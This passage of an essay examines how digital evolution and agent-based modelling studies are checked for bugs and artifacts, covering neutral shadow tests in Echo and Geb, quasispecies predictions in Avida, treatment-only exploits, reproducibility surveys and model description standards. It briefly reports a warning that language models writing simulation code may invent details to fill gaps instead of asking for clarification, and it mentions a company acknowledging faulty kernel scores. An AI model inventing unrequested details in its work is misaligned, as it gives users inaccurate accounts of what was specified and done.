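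Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding the functions from which organisms could build EQU. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good answer if the claim is that complex features can evolve when simpler ones are useful. But the researchers chose which functions to reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such a convenient series of steps occurs in nature.

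### Subtracting what chance would have done

A genotype that isn't useful can still last a long time because nothing happens to remove it. To measure how long genotypes last by chance, researchers can run a neutral shadow population with the same births, deaths and mutation rate as the real one, but with the individuals that reproduce and die chosen at random.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, applied this method to Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland. Echo's agents gather resources, which the program represents as letters. They can fight, trade and mate, and their genomes consist of the same letters. An agent reproduces once it has collected enough letters to copy its genome. Bedau and colleagues wanted to know whether Echo keeps producing new adaptations, as life on Earth apparently has. Their method works as follows:

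1. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, a random member of the shadow population also reproduces. Its offspring inherits its genotype unless a mutation creates a new one.
2. Whenever an agent dies in Echo, a random member of the shadow population dies too. Shadow individuals have no resources and do not interact, and nothing that happens to them affects Echo.
3. In both populations, every genotype has a counter that increases by one for each time step in which the genotype exists. The value of this counter is the genotype's activity.
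4. The program divides the total activity of the genotypes present by their number, which gives the mean activity of each population.
5. The researchers subtract the shadow's mean from Echo's. They count only a clearly positive remainder as evidence of adaptation.

For example, suppose Echo has 10 genotypes with a total activity of 5,000, and the shadow has 20 genotypes with a total of 4,000. The means are 500 and 200, so 300 remains after subtraction. The shadow often has more genotypes because no selection removes the poor ones.

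This calculation measures how long adaptations last, but a system could score well by keeping a few old ones forever. Bedau and colleagues therefore also measured new activity. They found the counter value at which a genotype was equally likely to have come from Echo or from the shadow, and set a narrow band around it. Genotypes in this band have lasted just long enough to count as new adaptations. In one run, this value was 210,000 time steps and the band ran from 170,000 to 250,000.

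The subtraction matters most when the mutation rate is close to zero. Echo then usually has a single genotype, whose counter goes up by one at every step of the run. On a graph, this looks like adaptive success that grows without limit. The shadow's graph looks the same, so subtracting it leaves nothing.

At very high mutation rates, Echo also showed no more adaptation than its shadow. At intermediate rates, when agents interacted often and paid a substantial tax in resources, genotypes lasted longer than chance would explain, and new adaptations continued to appear. But the number of genotypes did not keep growing. Bedau and colleagues contrast this with the fossil record, where the number of families has kept growing since the Cambrian.

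The contrast with the fossil record is weaker than the result for Echo, because nobody can run a shadow of the fossil record. Bedau and colleagues instead assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. They also acknowledge that recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the growth. Other artificial systems resembled Echo, however. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that none of the artificial life models Bedau had tested by then, including Tierra, showed unbounded growth.

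### What selection favoured in Echo

If genotypes persist longer than they do in a neutral shadow model, selection is favouring something, but the comparison does not identify what. In *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?*, Smith and Bedau (2000) found out what it was in Echo by examining the history of individual genomes rather than by comparing the model with a shadow. Holland had built Echo to illustrate systems in which simple agents combine into many kinds of larger unit, as cells combine into bodies. Smith and Bedau concluded from this evidence that Echo lacks such a diversity of hierarchically organised groups.

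In one run, the agents all traded the letter *a*. The early genomes contained four copies of it. Genomes with five copies replaced them, and genomes with six later replaced those. Neither extra *a* improved anything the agents did. One was in a string that mattered only in combat, which never occurred in this population, and the other was in a string where only the length mattered. Yet the population grew with each replacement. The same pattern appeared in run after run. Sometimes a burst of fighting destroyed the traders, and then a new succession began.

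Smith and Bedau traced the advantage to the way Echo handles reproduction and tax. In one of their examples, the genome contains five copies of the traded letter, *c*, which is also the scarcest:

- An agent reproduces when it holds ten *c*'s. Five go into the offspring's genome, the offspring receives two more as a reserve, and the parent keeps three.
- At each time step, an agent has a 20% chance of receiving a tax bill. If it does not hold enough letters to copy its genome, which here means five *c*'s, it dies.

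Immediately after reproduction, both parent and offspring hold too few *c*'s to survive a tax. A genome with six copies of *c* needs twelve before it can reproduce. Its carriers reproduce less often, live longer and form a larger population.

Selection was therefore real, but it favoured a way of coping with Echo's bookkeeping. Anyone who presented the growing populations as evidence that trade makes societies more successful would be reporting an artifact. Comparison with a neutral shadow would not have exposed the error, because genomes with more copies of the traded letter do persist longer than chance would allow, so the subtraction counts them as adaptations. Smith and Bedau's tax rate and frequency of interaction also appear to lie within the range where Bedau and colleagues had found adaptation beyond the shadow.

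Two other coding choices shaped what could evolve. The program checks whether two agents can fight, then whether they can trade, and then whether they can mate. Agents that trade cannot mate in the same encounter, so constant trading prevented mating even among agents whose genomes allowed it. Agents in this version of Echo also cannot gather the letters that tax and death return to the environment.

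### Geb and a shadow that starts again

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon reported the first artificial system to pass the test that Echo had failed. The system, Geb, has no fitness function. Up to 400 agents live on a 20-by-20 grid, where they can turn, move, reproduce and kill. A neural network controls each agent, and rules in the agent's genome determine how the network grows. Channon attached the activity counters to parts of these rules, because whole genomes changed too often to track usefully.

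In a run of six million time steps with over 580 million births, mean activity rose far above the shadow's and new activity remained positive. Channon responded by looking for weaknesses in the test. He changed it in three main ways:

| Original test | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The shadow runs separately from start to finish | It drifts so far from the real population that it no longer shows what chance would do to that population | Every 1,000 time steps, the program copies the real population into the shadow |
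| The researcher subtracts one population average from another | Each time the shadow restarts, it soon loses its least active rules, which pushes its average up | The program compares the two populations rule by rule |
| The result is a mean | One rule that never disappears can raise the mean forever | The result is also a median |

Under the revised test, a rule gains a point if, at the end of an interval, it survives in the real population but not in the shadow. It loses a point if the reverse happens, and its score stays the same if it survives in both. A rule that survives 100 intervals in the real population but disappears from the shadow in 30 of them therefore scores 30. A useless rule is as likely to disappear from one population as from the other, so its score should fluctuate around zero. No score in any of the 20 runs fell as low as −30, and Channon used 30 as the threshold for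 counting a rule as an adaptation.

The median matters when a system has a limited number of rules, because a single rule can raise the mean. Suppose nine rules stay at a score of 10 and a tenth gains a point in every interval. After 1,000 intervals the mean is about 109 and still rising, while the median remains 10. In Geb, the median kept rising, and Channon concluded that the typical rule was accumulating activity.

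Five of the 20 revised runs did not follow this pattern. The population almost died out in three of them, and the only remaining species stopped reproducing in the other two. Channon attributes this to the small populations, which is plausible, but he had not yet been able to test larger ones. Calling the growth "unbounded" is also an extrapolation, because a finite run can show only that growth had not stopped by the time the run ended.

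Channon designed the revised test while working on the system he meant to evaluate with it, so outside attempts to defeat the test are useful evidence. He reports that Stout and Spector built several deliberately unlifelike systems to try to get a false pass, but none succeeded. Channon also rejects an earlier claim of unbounded evolution in two models by Maley, partly because one showed less new activity than its shadow and the other showed lower mean activity.

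But passing the test doesn't show what the agents have adapted to. In every run, the first species to dominate Geb consisted of agents that turned in circles while trying to mate and kill. They mated with the agent in front of them just before killing it. Geb places a newborn in the square beyond the parent's mate if that square is free, so the offspring usually appeared out of the killer's path. The strategy succeeded partly because of this placement rule, and might do worse if newborns appeared in a random neighbouring square. Channon could work this out because the early networks were simple. He found later ones too complicated to understand, so nobody knows how many of the long-lasting rules depend on similar details.

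### A prediction from outside the platform

Some experiments test a theory that was developed independently of the platform. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, used digital organisms to test quasispecies theory, a mathematical account of evolution under frequent mutation that dates from the 1970s. According to the theory, selection favours the group of genotypes, linked by mutation, that has the highest average replication rate. A fast-replicating genotype can therefore lose to a slower one if mutations do more damage to its offspring.

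A simplified calculation shows why the winner should depend on the mutation rate. Suppose a genotype copies itself at rate w, each offspring carries U mutations on average, and a fraction d of mutations are fatal. If mutations occur independently, the fraction of offspring without a fatal mutation is e^(−Ud), so the genotype's effective rate of increase is

w × e^(−Ud)

Let a fast genotype have w = 1.5 and d = 0.8, and a robust one have w = 1 and d = 0.3.

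| Mutations per offspring | Fast genotype | Robust genotype | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.86 | Fast |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.64 | Robust |

The two are equal when U = ln(1.5)/(0.8 − 0.3), or about 0.81. Above that rate, the slower genotype should win.

Wilke and colleagues evolved two populations from each of 40 different ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as the most common one from the high-mutation population. They let the two genotypes in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the faster genotype won at low mutation rates and the slower one won at high rates. The slower genotypes were also more robust to mutation, as the theory requires.

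A bug is less likely to produce this result than an unexpected one, because the theory specified the pattern in advance. The competitions could have turned out in at least four ways: the fast genotype could win at every mutation rate, the slow one could win at every rate, or the winner could change in either direction as the rate increased. If a bug were equally likely to produce each pattern, it would match the prediction one time in four. If the theory were correct and the code worked, the results would almost certainly match, so a match should raise the odds of the theory relative to a bug about fourfold. By contrast, a researcher who explains a result only after seeing it can usually find an explanation for any of the four patterns.

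The competitions all used the same platform, so a bug that produced the predicted pattern in one pair could easily produce it in all 12. Multiplying one quarter by itself for each pair would therefore be a mistake. The agreement between pairs does show that the result does not depend on one peculiar ancestor.

More precise predictions are harder to match by accident. In the invented example, a researcher could measure w and d for each genotype and predict that the winner will change at 0.81 mutations per offspring. If the platform produced three times as many mutations as its settings specified, the change would occur at a setting of 0.27. The researcher would notice the fault by comparing these numbers, but would miss it by checking only that the slow genotype eventually wins.

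Researchers have little reason to keep looking for bugs once a result matches theory, or any other expectation. A prediction is therefore most convincing when they finish testing the platform before running the decisive experiment.

### An exploit that only the treatment can reach

Most experiments compare a treatment with a control, and researchers repeat both many times with different random seeds. If a bug adds 5 points to every population's score, the error cancels when they subtract the control's score from the treatment's. Subtraction doesn't remove the error if the bug affects only the treatment.

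Suppose researchers want to know whether a changing environment makes digital organisms more complex. In the treatment, the platform regularly switches between two lists of rewarded calculations, while in the control it uses one list throughout. Changing the list has no true effect on complexity, but each switch also clears the platform's record of rewards already given, so an organism can collect a reward again by repeating a calculation just after the switch. Organisms evolve extra instructions to time this, which add 5 points to their measured complexity.

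Control populations never experience a switch and cannot evolve the exploit. If they average 100 points, the treated populations average 105. With a standard deviation of 10 points between populations, more replicates have this effect:

| Populations in each group | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
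| 50 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 5.0 | less than 0.000001 |

With five populations in each group, the researchers would probably report, correctly, that there is no clear effect, but with 50 they would get a significant result. The statistics are correct in that the two groups do differ, but the researchers cannot find out why by running more populations.

The other checks might not help either. Disabling the extra instructions would remove the 5 points and seem to confirm that organisms had adapted to a changing environment. The instructions would outlast their counterparts in a neutral shadow because they do help their carriers reproduce. The result would also agree with any theory that had predicted that changing environments increase complexity.

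An exploit can also bias the comparison when both groups can reach it. In the earlier calculation, an exploit that arose once in 100,000 births took an average of 139 generations to become established. After 100 generations, about 51% of populations would have it. If the treatment doubles the mutation rate, and with it the rate at which the exploit arises, about 76% of treated populations would have it. An exploit worth 5 points would then create a false difference of about 1.25 points between the groups, ignoring the time it takes to spread. Treatments that change the population size or the length of a run can have the same effect.

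The table compares the checks by the faults they can expose.

| Check | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Knockouts | A reward that does not depend on the organism's code | Backup instructions, if researchers disable one at a time, and exploits that have their own instructions |
| Lineage tracing with reversed mutations | A mutation that was present by luck and contributed nothing | A fault in the platform that affected the whole lineage |
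| Withheld rewards | Dependence on one particular reward, or an easy loophole in scoring the main function | A loophole that organisms can reach only through the other rewards |
| Neutral shadow | Genotypes that persist by chance | Any exploit or coding choice that selection favours |
| Prediction made beforehand | A bug that produces a different pattern or, if the prediction is numerical, a different value | A bug that happens to produce the predicted result |
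| Control group with replicates | A lucky run, or a fault that adds the same amount to both groups | An exploit that is easier to reach in the treatment |

The researchers in the invented experiment could expose their fault with a sham treatment, in which the platform switches between two identical lists of rewards, so the switching code runs but the environment never changes. If the treated populations still gain 5 points, the switching code is responsible. Medical researchers similarly use placebos to give the control group everything except the ingredient they want to test. In digital evolution, this means running as much of the treatment's code as possible in the control. A sham treatment would not expose a fault in the part left out of the control, such as a mistake in scoring a calculation that appears only on the second list.

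## What surveys and published records show about checking in practice

Sham treatments and independent rebuilds can expose faults only if researchers do them. Surveys give some idea of how often researchers share their code, test it and rebuild each other's models. These surveys cover evolutionary computation, which uses evolution to solve practical and mathematical problems, and agent-based modelling in ecology and the social sciences. Nobody appears to have surveyed the artificial life conferences or the journal *Artificial Life* in the same way, so the figures are only a rough guide to digital evolution.

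### Rerunning and rebuilding

*Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of study by what a second team keeps from the original experiment.

| Kind of study | Code | Random seeds | Settings and test problems | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Original | Original | Original | Whether the program produces exactly the published result |
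| Reproducibility | Original | New | Original | Whether the result was a lucky run |
| Replicability | New | New | Original | Whether the result depends on the original code |
| Generalisability | Original or new | New | New | Whether the result holds under other conditions |

Tests of repeatability or reproducibility miss most bugs. In the invented platform, a mistyped comparison exempts genomes longer than 255 instructions from the cost of copying. Anyone who runs the same code with the same seed gets the same long genomes. New seeds produce different populations, but long genomes are still exempt and still take over. A second programmer who wrote the comparison correctly would get a different result, and López-Ibáñez and colleagues consider two teams unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

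Rerunning the original code is still useful when a rebuild fails. López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend going back one step at a time, to the original settings, then the original code, then the original seeds if possible, to find where the difference comes from. Radax and Rengs could not do this with Epstein's model because they had no source code. Even if the code no longer ran, they could have read it to see how it handled the seven choices they were unsure about.

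The terminology is confusing. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose definitions López-Ibáñez and colleagues adapted, swapped the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in August 2020. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, use "replication" for writing a new implementation, while *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022) uses it for rerunning existing code. A claim that others replicated a model may therefore mean that they rewrote the program or only that they reran it.

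### Public code

*The Practice of Archiving Model Code of Agent-Based Models* (Janssen, 2017) reviewed 2,367 journal articles from 1990 to 2014 and found that about 10% made their code available. *On code sharing and model documentation of published individual and agent-based models* (Janssen, Pritchard and Lee, 2020) surveyed about 7,500 publications and found that the share had risen to 18%.

In the most detailed recent survey, *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues (2026) examined 168 papers published between 2016 and 2025 in one track of the field's main conference. They read each paper, looked for supplementary material and followed the links. If they found code, they spent up to two hours installing and running it.

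| What they found | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any material beyond the paper itself | 62 | 36.9% |
| Both code and data | 18 | 10.7% |
| Only a supplementary PDF | 12 | 7.1% |
| Links that no longer worked | 11 | 6.5% |
| Enough to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the authors | 3 | 1.8% |

These figures are probably generous, because Da Ros and colleagues gave credit for a checklist item whenever they found at least some evidence of it. Random seeds were among the least reported details. Seven of the ten award-winning papers came with additional material, compared with about a third of the papers that were not nominated. The completeness of reporting did not change significantly over the ten years.

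The track covers combinatorial optimisation, such as planning delivery routes, and researchers who use digital evolution to study biology may have different habits. Da Ros and colleagues also did not check whether any result was correct, so a paper with complete, working code could get a perfect score on their checklist even if its main finding came from a bug.

They also tested a language model as an assessor. It agreed with the human assessors on 76.8% of the items in an average paper, but it could not process 13 of the 168 papers because their repositories contained too many files. Using a model might reduce the work needed for large surveys, including one of artificial life, though it too assesses reporting rather than correctness.

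The code that authors share may not be the code they used for the paper. In *Publishing Identifiable Experiment Code And Configuration Is Important, Good and Easy*, Vaughan and Wawerla (2012) describe a graduate student's request for the source code of one of their multi-robot simulations. They had kept every version of the program but had not marked the one they used for the paper, and they had changed the code since then. They could find approximately the right version from the dates, but neither they nor the student could know how it differed from the one behind the paper. They propose publishing the exact code for every experiment that supports a claim.

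In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in replicating an influential 2016 model of trading on stock exchanges. The 2016 paper omitted details they needed, so they turned to code that the original researchers had released with a later paper, but its results did not match the published numbers. By combining the paper and the code, they reproduced most of the qualitative relationships but not the numbers in the more complex settings. Several of the original conclusions also depended on how they interpreted one rule for the traders. Under another reading of the rule, splitting trade between two exchanges made traders better off in most experiments, which changes the model's implications.

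Public code can also discourage people from writing their own. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* argues that shared code makes rerunning easier but creates new problems for independent confirmation. López-Ibáñez and colleagues cite Dimo Brockhoff's 2015 report that a bug in one implementation of an evolutionary algorithm had spread to many other software packages because developers had not written independent versions. The bug may have affected the results of hundreds of papers, but it would have been much harder to identify without public code.

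### How often researchers test or rebuild

For *Testing NetLogo model code* (2026), Railsback, Bliven and colleagues searched 69 recent papers in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* and about 160 in *Ecological Modelling*. Only three mentioned testing their code, and none of the three used formal or documented tests.

Railsback and colleagues conclude that many published studies rely on software that probably contains undiscovered errors. They argue that modellers who test thoroughly would say so, since it makes their work more credible. This is reasonable, but some modellers may consider testing too routine to mention, so the true share who test is probably higher than three in 229. The survey also did not directly measure how many of the programs have bugs, or whether the bugs matter.

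A small team can carry out the recommended checks. A modeller writes each important part of the model a second time, in a spreadsheet or another language, and compares the two versions under every condition that could arise in the full model. The modeller also follows individual agents through a run and checks what happens to them. These tests suit evolutionary models well because selection can drive a population into conditions that the programmer considered too unusual to try.

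*Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (Grimm, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest coordinated attempt to rebuild models. In 2009, members and associates of an ecology department in Leipzig chose 18 models they had not helped develop, 17 of them published. They wrote a standard description of each model, programmed it in the modelling language NetLogo and tried to reproduce at least one main result. This took two to twelve working days per model, and five on average.

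The article reports 15 successes, but its table lists 14, along with two partial successes and two failures. A NetLogo forum post announcing the study, *Replicating models with NetLogo and the ODD protocol*, also gives 14. The article's text mentions only one of the failures, an unpublished model. The other failure in the table is a published model of how parents feed their young.

The sample included several evolutionary models. The team reproduced the main results of a spatial snowdrift game, in which cooperation evolved only to a limited extent, and of a model in which the option to stay out of a game helps cooperation. They only partly reproduced a model of how virulence evolves in pathogens, because its description lacked some parameters and equations.

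These results are encouraging, but they don't mean that about 80% of published models are free of serious faults. The team avoided very complex models, and a success meant only that the results looked qualitatively similar. By this standard, a rebuild of Riolo and colleagues' tag model at three pairings would have counted as a success, even though the model had been misinterpreted. The failures are just as hard to interpret, because eight of the 18 descriptions lacked important information, so a mismatch could come from a gap in the description rather than a bug.

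Wilensky and Rand wrote in 2007 that, apart from a few classics, nobody but the original developers had replicated most agent-based models, and Ratliff-Crain and colleagues still call replication relatively rare. In 2024 the main evolutionary computation conference introduced a track for benchmarking and reproducibility. Da Ros and colleagues found that only one of its 18 accepted papers had replication as its main aim.

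Career incentives explain much of this. López-Ibáñez and colleagues point out that confirming a result seems to add little, and that researchers who contradict one have to persuade reviewers that their new program is right and the old one wrong. Publishing code also makes it easier for others to find mistakes in it, which may lead to a rejection or a retraction.

The same article describes a bias in how researchers check their work. The inventor of a new method is more likely to search the code for bugs when the method performs badly than when it performs well. Suppose that ten experiments contain a bug that makes the new method look worse, and ten contain one that makes it look better. If researchers find nine of the first ten bugs but only two of the others, they will publish one result that is too pessimistic and eight that are too optimistic.

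### What platform tests compare

Avida's developers do more automated checking than one would expect from these surveys. Avida's public source code includes tests, each with a set of configuration files and the saved output of an earlier run. A script runs the current version of Avida with the same configuration and random seed, then reports any difference from the saved output. These tests check repeatability and catch accidental changes, such as when a new feature alters the order in which organisms reproduce.

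A test that compares new output with stored output cannot catch a bug that was already in the code when the developers stored the output. If the mistyped comparison had been there then, every later version would have to reproduce its effects to pass. A programmer who corrected the comparison would see the test fail and would have to recognise that the stored output was wrong.

These tests also need to be short, because developers run them often. In the earlier calculation, the rare exploit took 139 generations on average to start successfully, so a test that covers 20 generations would include that start only about 13% of the time. Running the test again would not help, because the seed is always the same.

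Unit tests check one component at a time against an answer the programmer already knows. Empirical, a software library from Ofria's group, has unit tests, and the second version of the evolution platform MABE is built on Empirical. Unit tests can find a bug that has been there from the start, if someone tests a case that triggers it.

The coarse random number generator described earlier shows how easy it is to choose a test that misses a bug. At a mutation rate of 1%, 328 of the generator's 32,768 outputs trigger a mutation, so the real rate is 1.001%. In a test on 100,000 genes, the programmer would expect 1,000 mutations, give or take about 30, and get about 1,001. The code would pass, even though it triples a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000.

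In *A Guide to Re-Implementing Agent-based Models*, Gürcan, Szczepanska and Antosz (2024) rewrote in Python a NetLogo model of how people form attitudes. They copied the original's state into the new version at the start of each automatic test, which then compared the agents in the two versions at every time step. The first tests used few agents and little randomness, and later ones gradually added more of both. A mismatch appears at the step where the programs first diverge, which is much easier to investigate than a difference in the final results. But the original program serves as the standard, so a programmer who removes every mismatch without asking which version is right will copy the original's bugs.

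### Descriptions that a computer can check

The most widely used standard for describing agent-based models is ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details), which Volker Grimm and others introduced in 2006. Its seven parts cover the model's purpose, its agents and their variables, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting conditions, any input data, and the details of each process. The team that rebuilt 18 models found that ODD worked well as a checklist for spotting what was missing from the original descriptions.

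ODD descriptions are mostly ordinary prose, which can be ambiguous. The format prompts authors to explain how agents reproduce, but "the agent with the higher score leaves an offspring" seems complete even though it omits what happens when the scores are equal. Edmonds and Hales showed that a model's results can depend heavily on how it handles such ties.

Two projects from 2026 try to make descriptions more precise. *VISA* (He, 2026) replaces prose with eight linked tables of symbols. A program applies nineteen consistency rules to them, including a check that the schedule covers the functions the agents are supposed to carry out. He described two NetLogo models in this format and reproduced them in Python from the tables. A third model passed all nineteen rules, but he could not reproduce it because it relied on unavailable data and a commercial library for the agents' movements. He designed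 the format and ran the tests himself, so it is still unclear whether other modellers would write equally complete tables.

The other project, FODD, adds formal specifications to ODD and generates the NetLogo code from them. Puga-Gonzalez and Shults, who worked on it, want readers who cannot program to have a description they know matches the code. Generating the code this way should prevent many of the mismatches that Galán and colleagues trace to the programmer, but any mistakes in the specification will carry over into the code.

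A consistency check has the same limit. A rule that ignores ties or always places newborns to the north can be consistent with the rest of the description. Precise descriptions would still make artifacts easier to find, because critics could see the rule and try a different one.

*The code is the model* argues, by contrast, that the source code should be the specification, with prose as documentation. The specification and the program then cannot disagree, by definition. But the code can still differ from what the developer intended, and without a separate specification a reviewer has less to compare it with.

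Descriptions matter more now that language models write simulation code. Railsback and colleagues accept that such code may contain fewer errors than a person's, but warn that a language model may fill a gap in the description with invented details instead of requesting clarification. If two teams give the same vague description to the same language model, it could fill the gap in the same way both times, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two human programmers.

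### Why there are so few corrections

López-Ibáñez and colleagues searched a database for corrections in three evolutionary computation journals and found eight errata among 2,484 papers, or about one in 310. There seems to be no similar count for digital evolution, and no list of papers in the field corrected or retracted because of a bug. No well-known result from Tierra or Avida appears to have been withdrawn because of one.

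Errata are an incomplete record of problems because critics usually publish their objections as new papers, as they did with Riolo and colleagues' tag model and Axelrod's norms model. Sakana AI acknowledged the fault in its kernel scores in a company post. A search for formal corrections would miss all three cases.

One reading of the short list is that serious faults are rare. Another is that they are common but few people look for them, and that those who find one seldom get a correction published. The number of errata cannot distinguish between these readings, because it depends on both the share of papers with a serious fault and the chance that such a fault leads to an erratum. If all eight errata corrected serious faults, the two must multiply to 0.32%:

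| Papers with a serious fault | Faults that lead to an erratum |
|---|---|
| 0.32% | 100% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 1.6% |

The first row is hard to believe. Someone would have to find and correct every serious fault, but few authors in this field provide enough material for a full reproduction, and few researchers attempt one. The other rows are all possible.

Some evidence supports the more optimistic reading. Creationists who searched Avida for a fatal flaw found only minor glitches, by Ofria's account, and exact arithmetic did not change the published FEARLUS results. The 18 rebuilds also allow a rough estimate of how often a fault affects a main result. Of the 17 published models, one failed and two succeeded only in part. If bugs in the original code caused all three problems, about 18% of these models had such a fault. If missing information caused all three, the rebuilds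 found none. Either figure could be too low for more complex models.

A random audit would give a better answer. At five days per model, rebuilding the models from 50 papers would take 250 working days, or about a year for one person. If none had a serious fault, the true rate would probably be below 6%. Large platforms would take much longer. Grimm and colleagues report that a NetLogo version of one detailed trout model took about six months. The auditors would also need to change the models' rules to look for artifacts.
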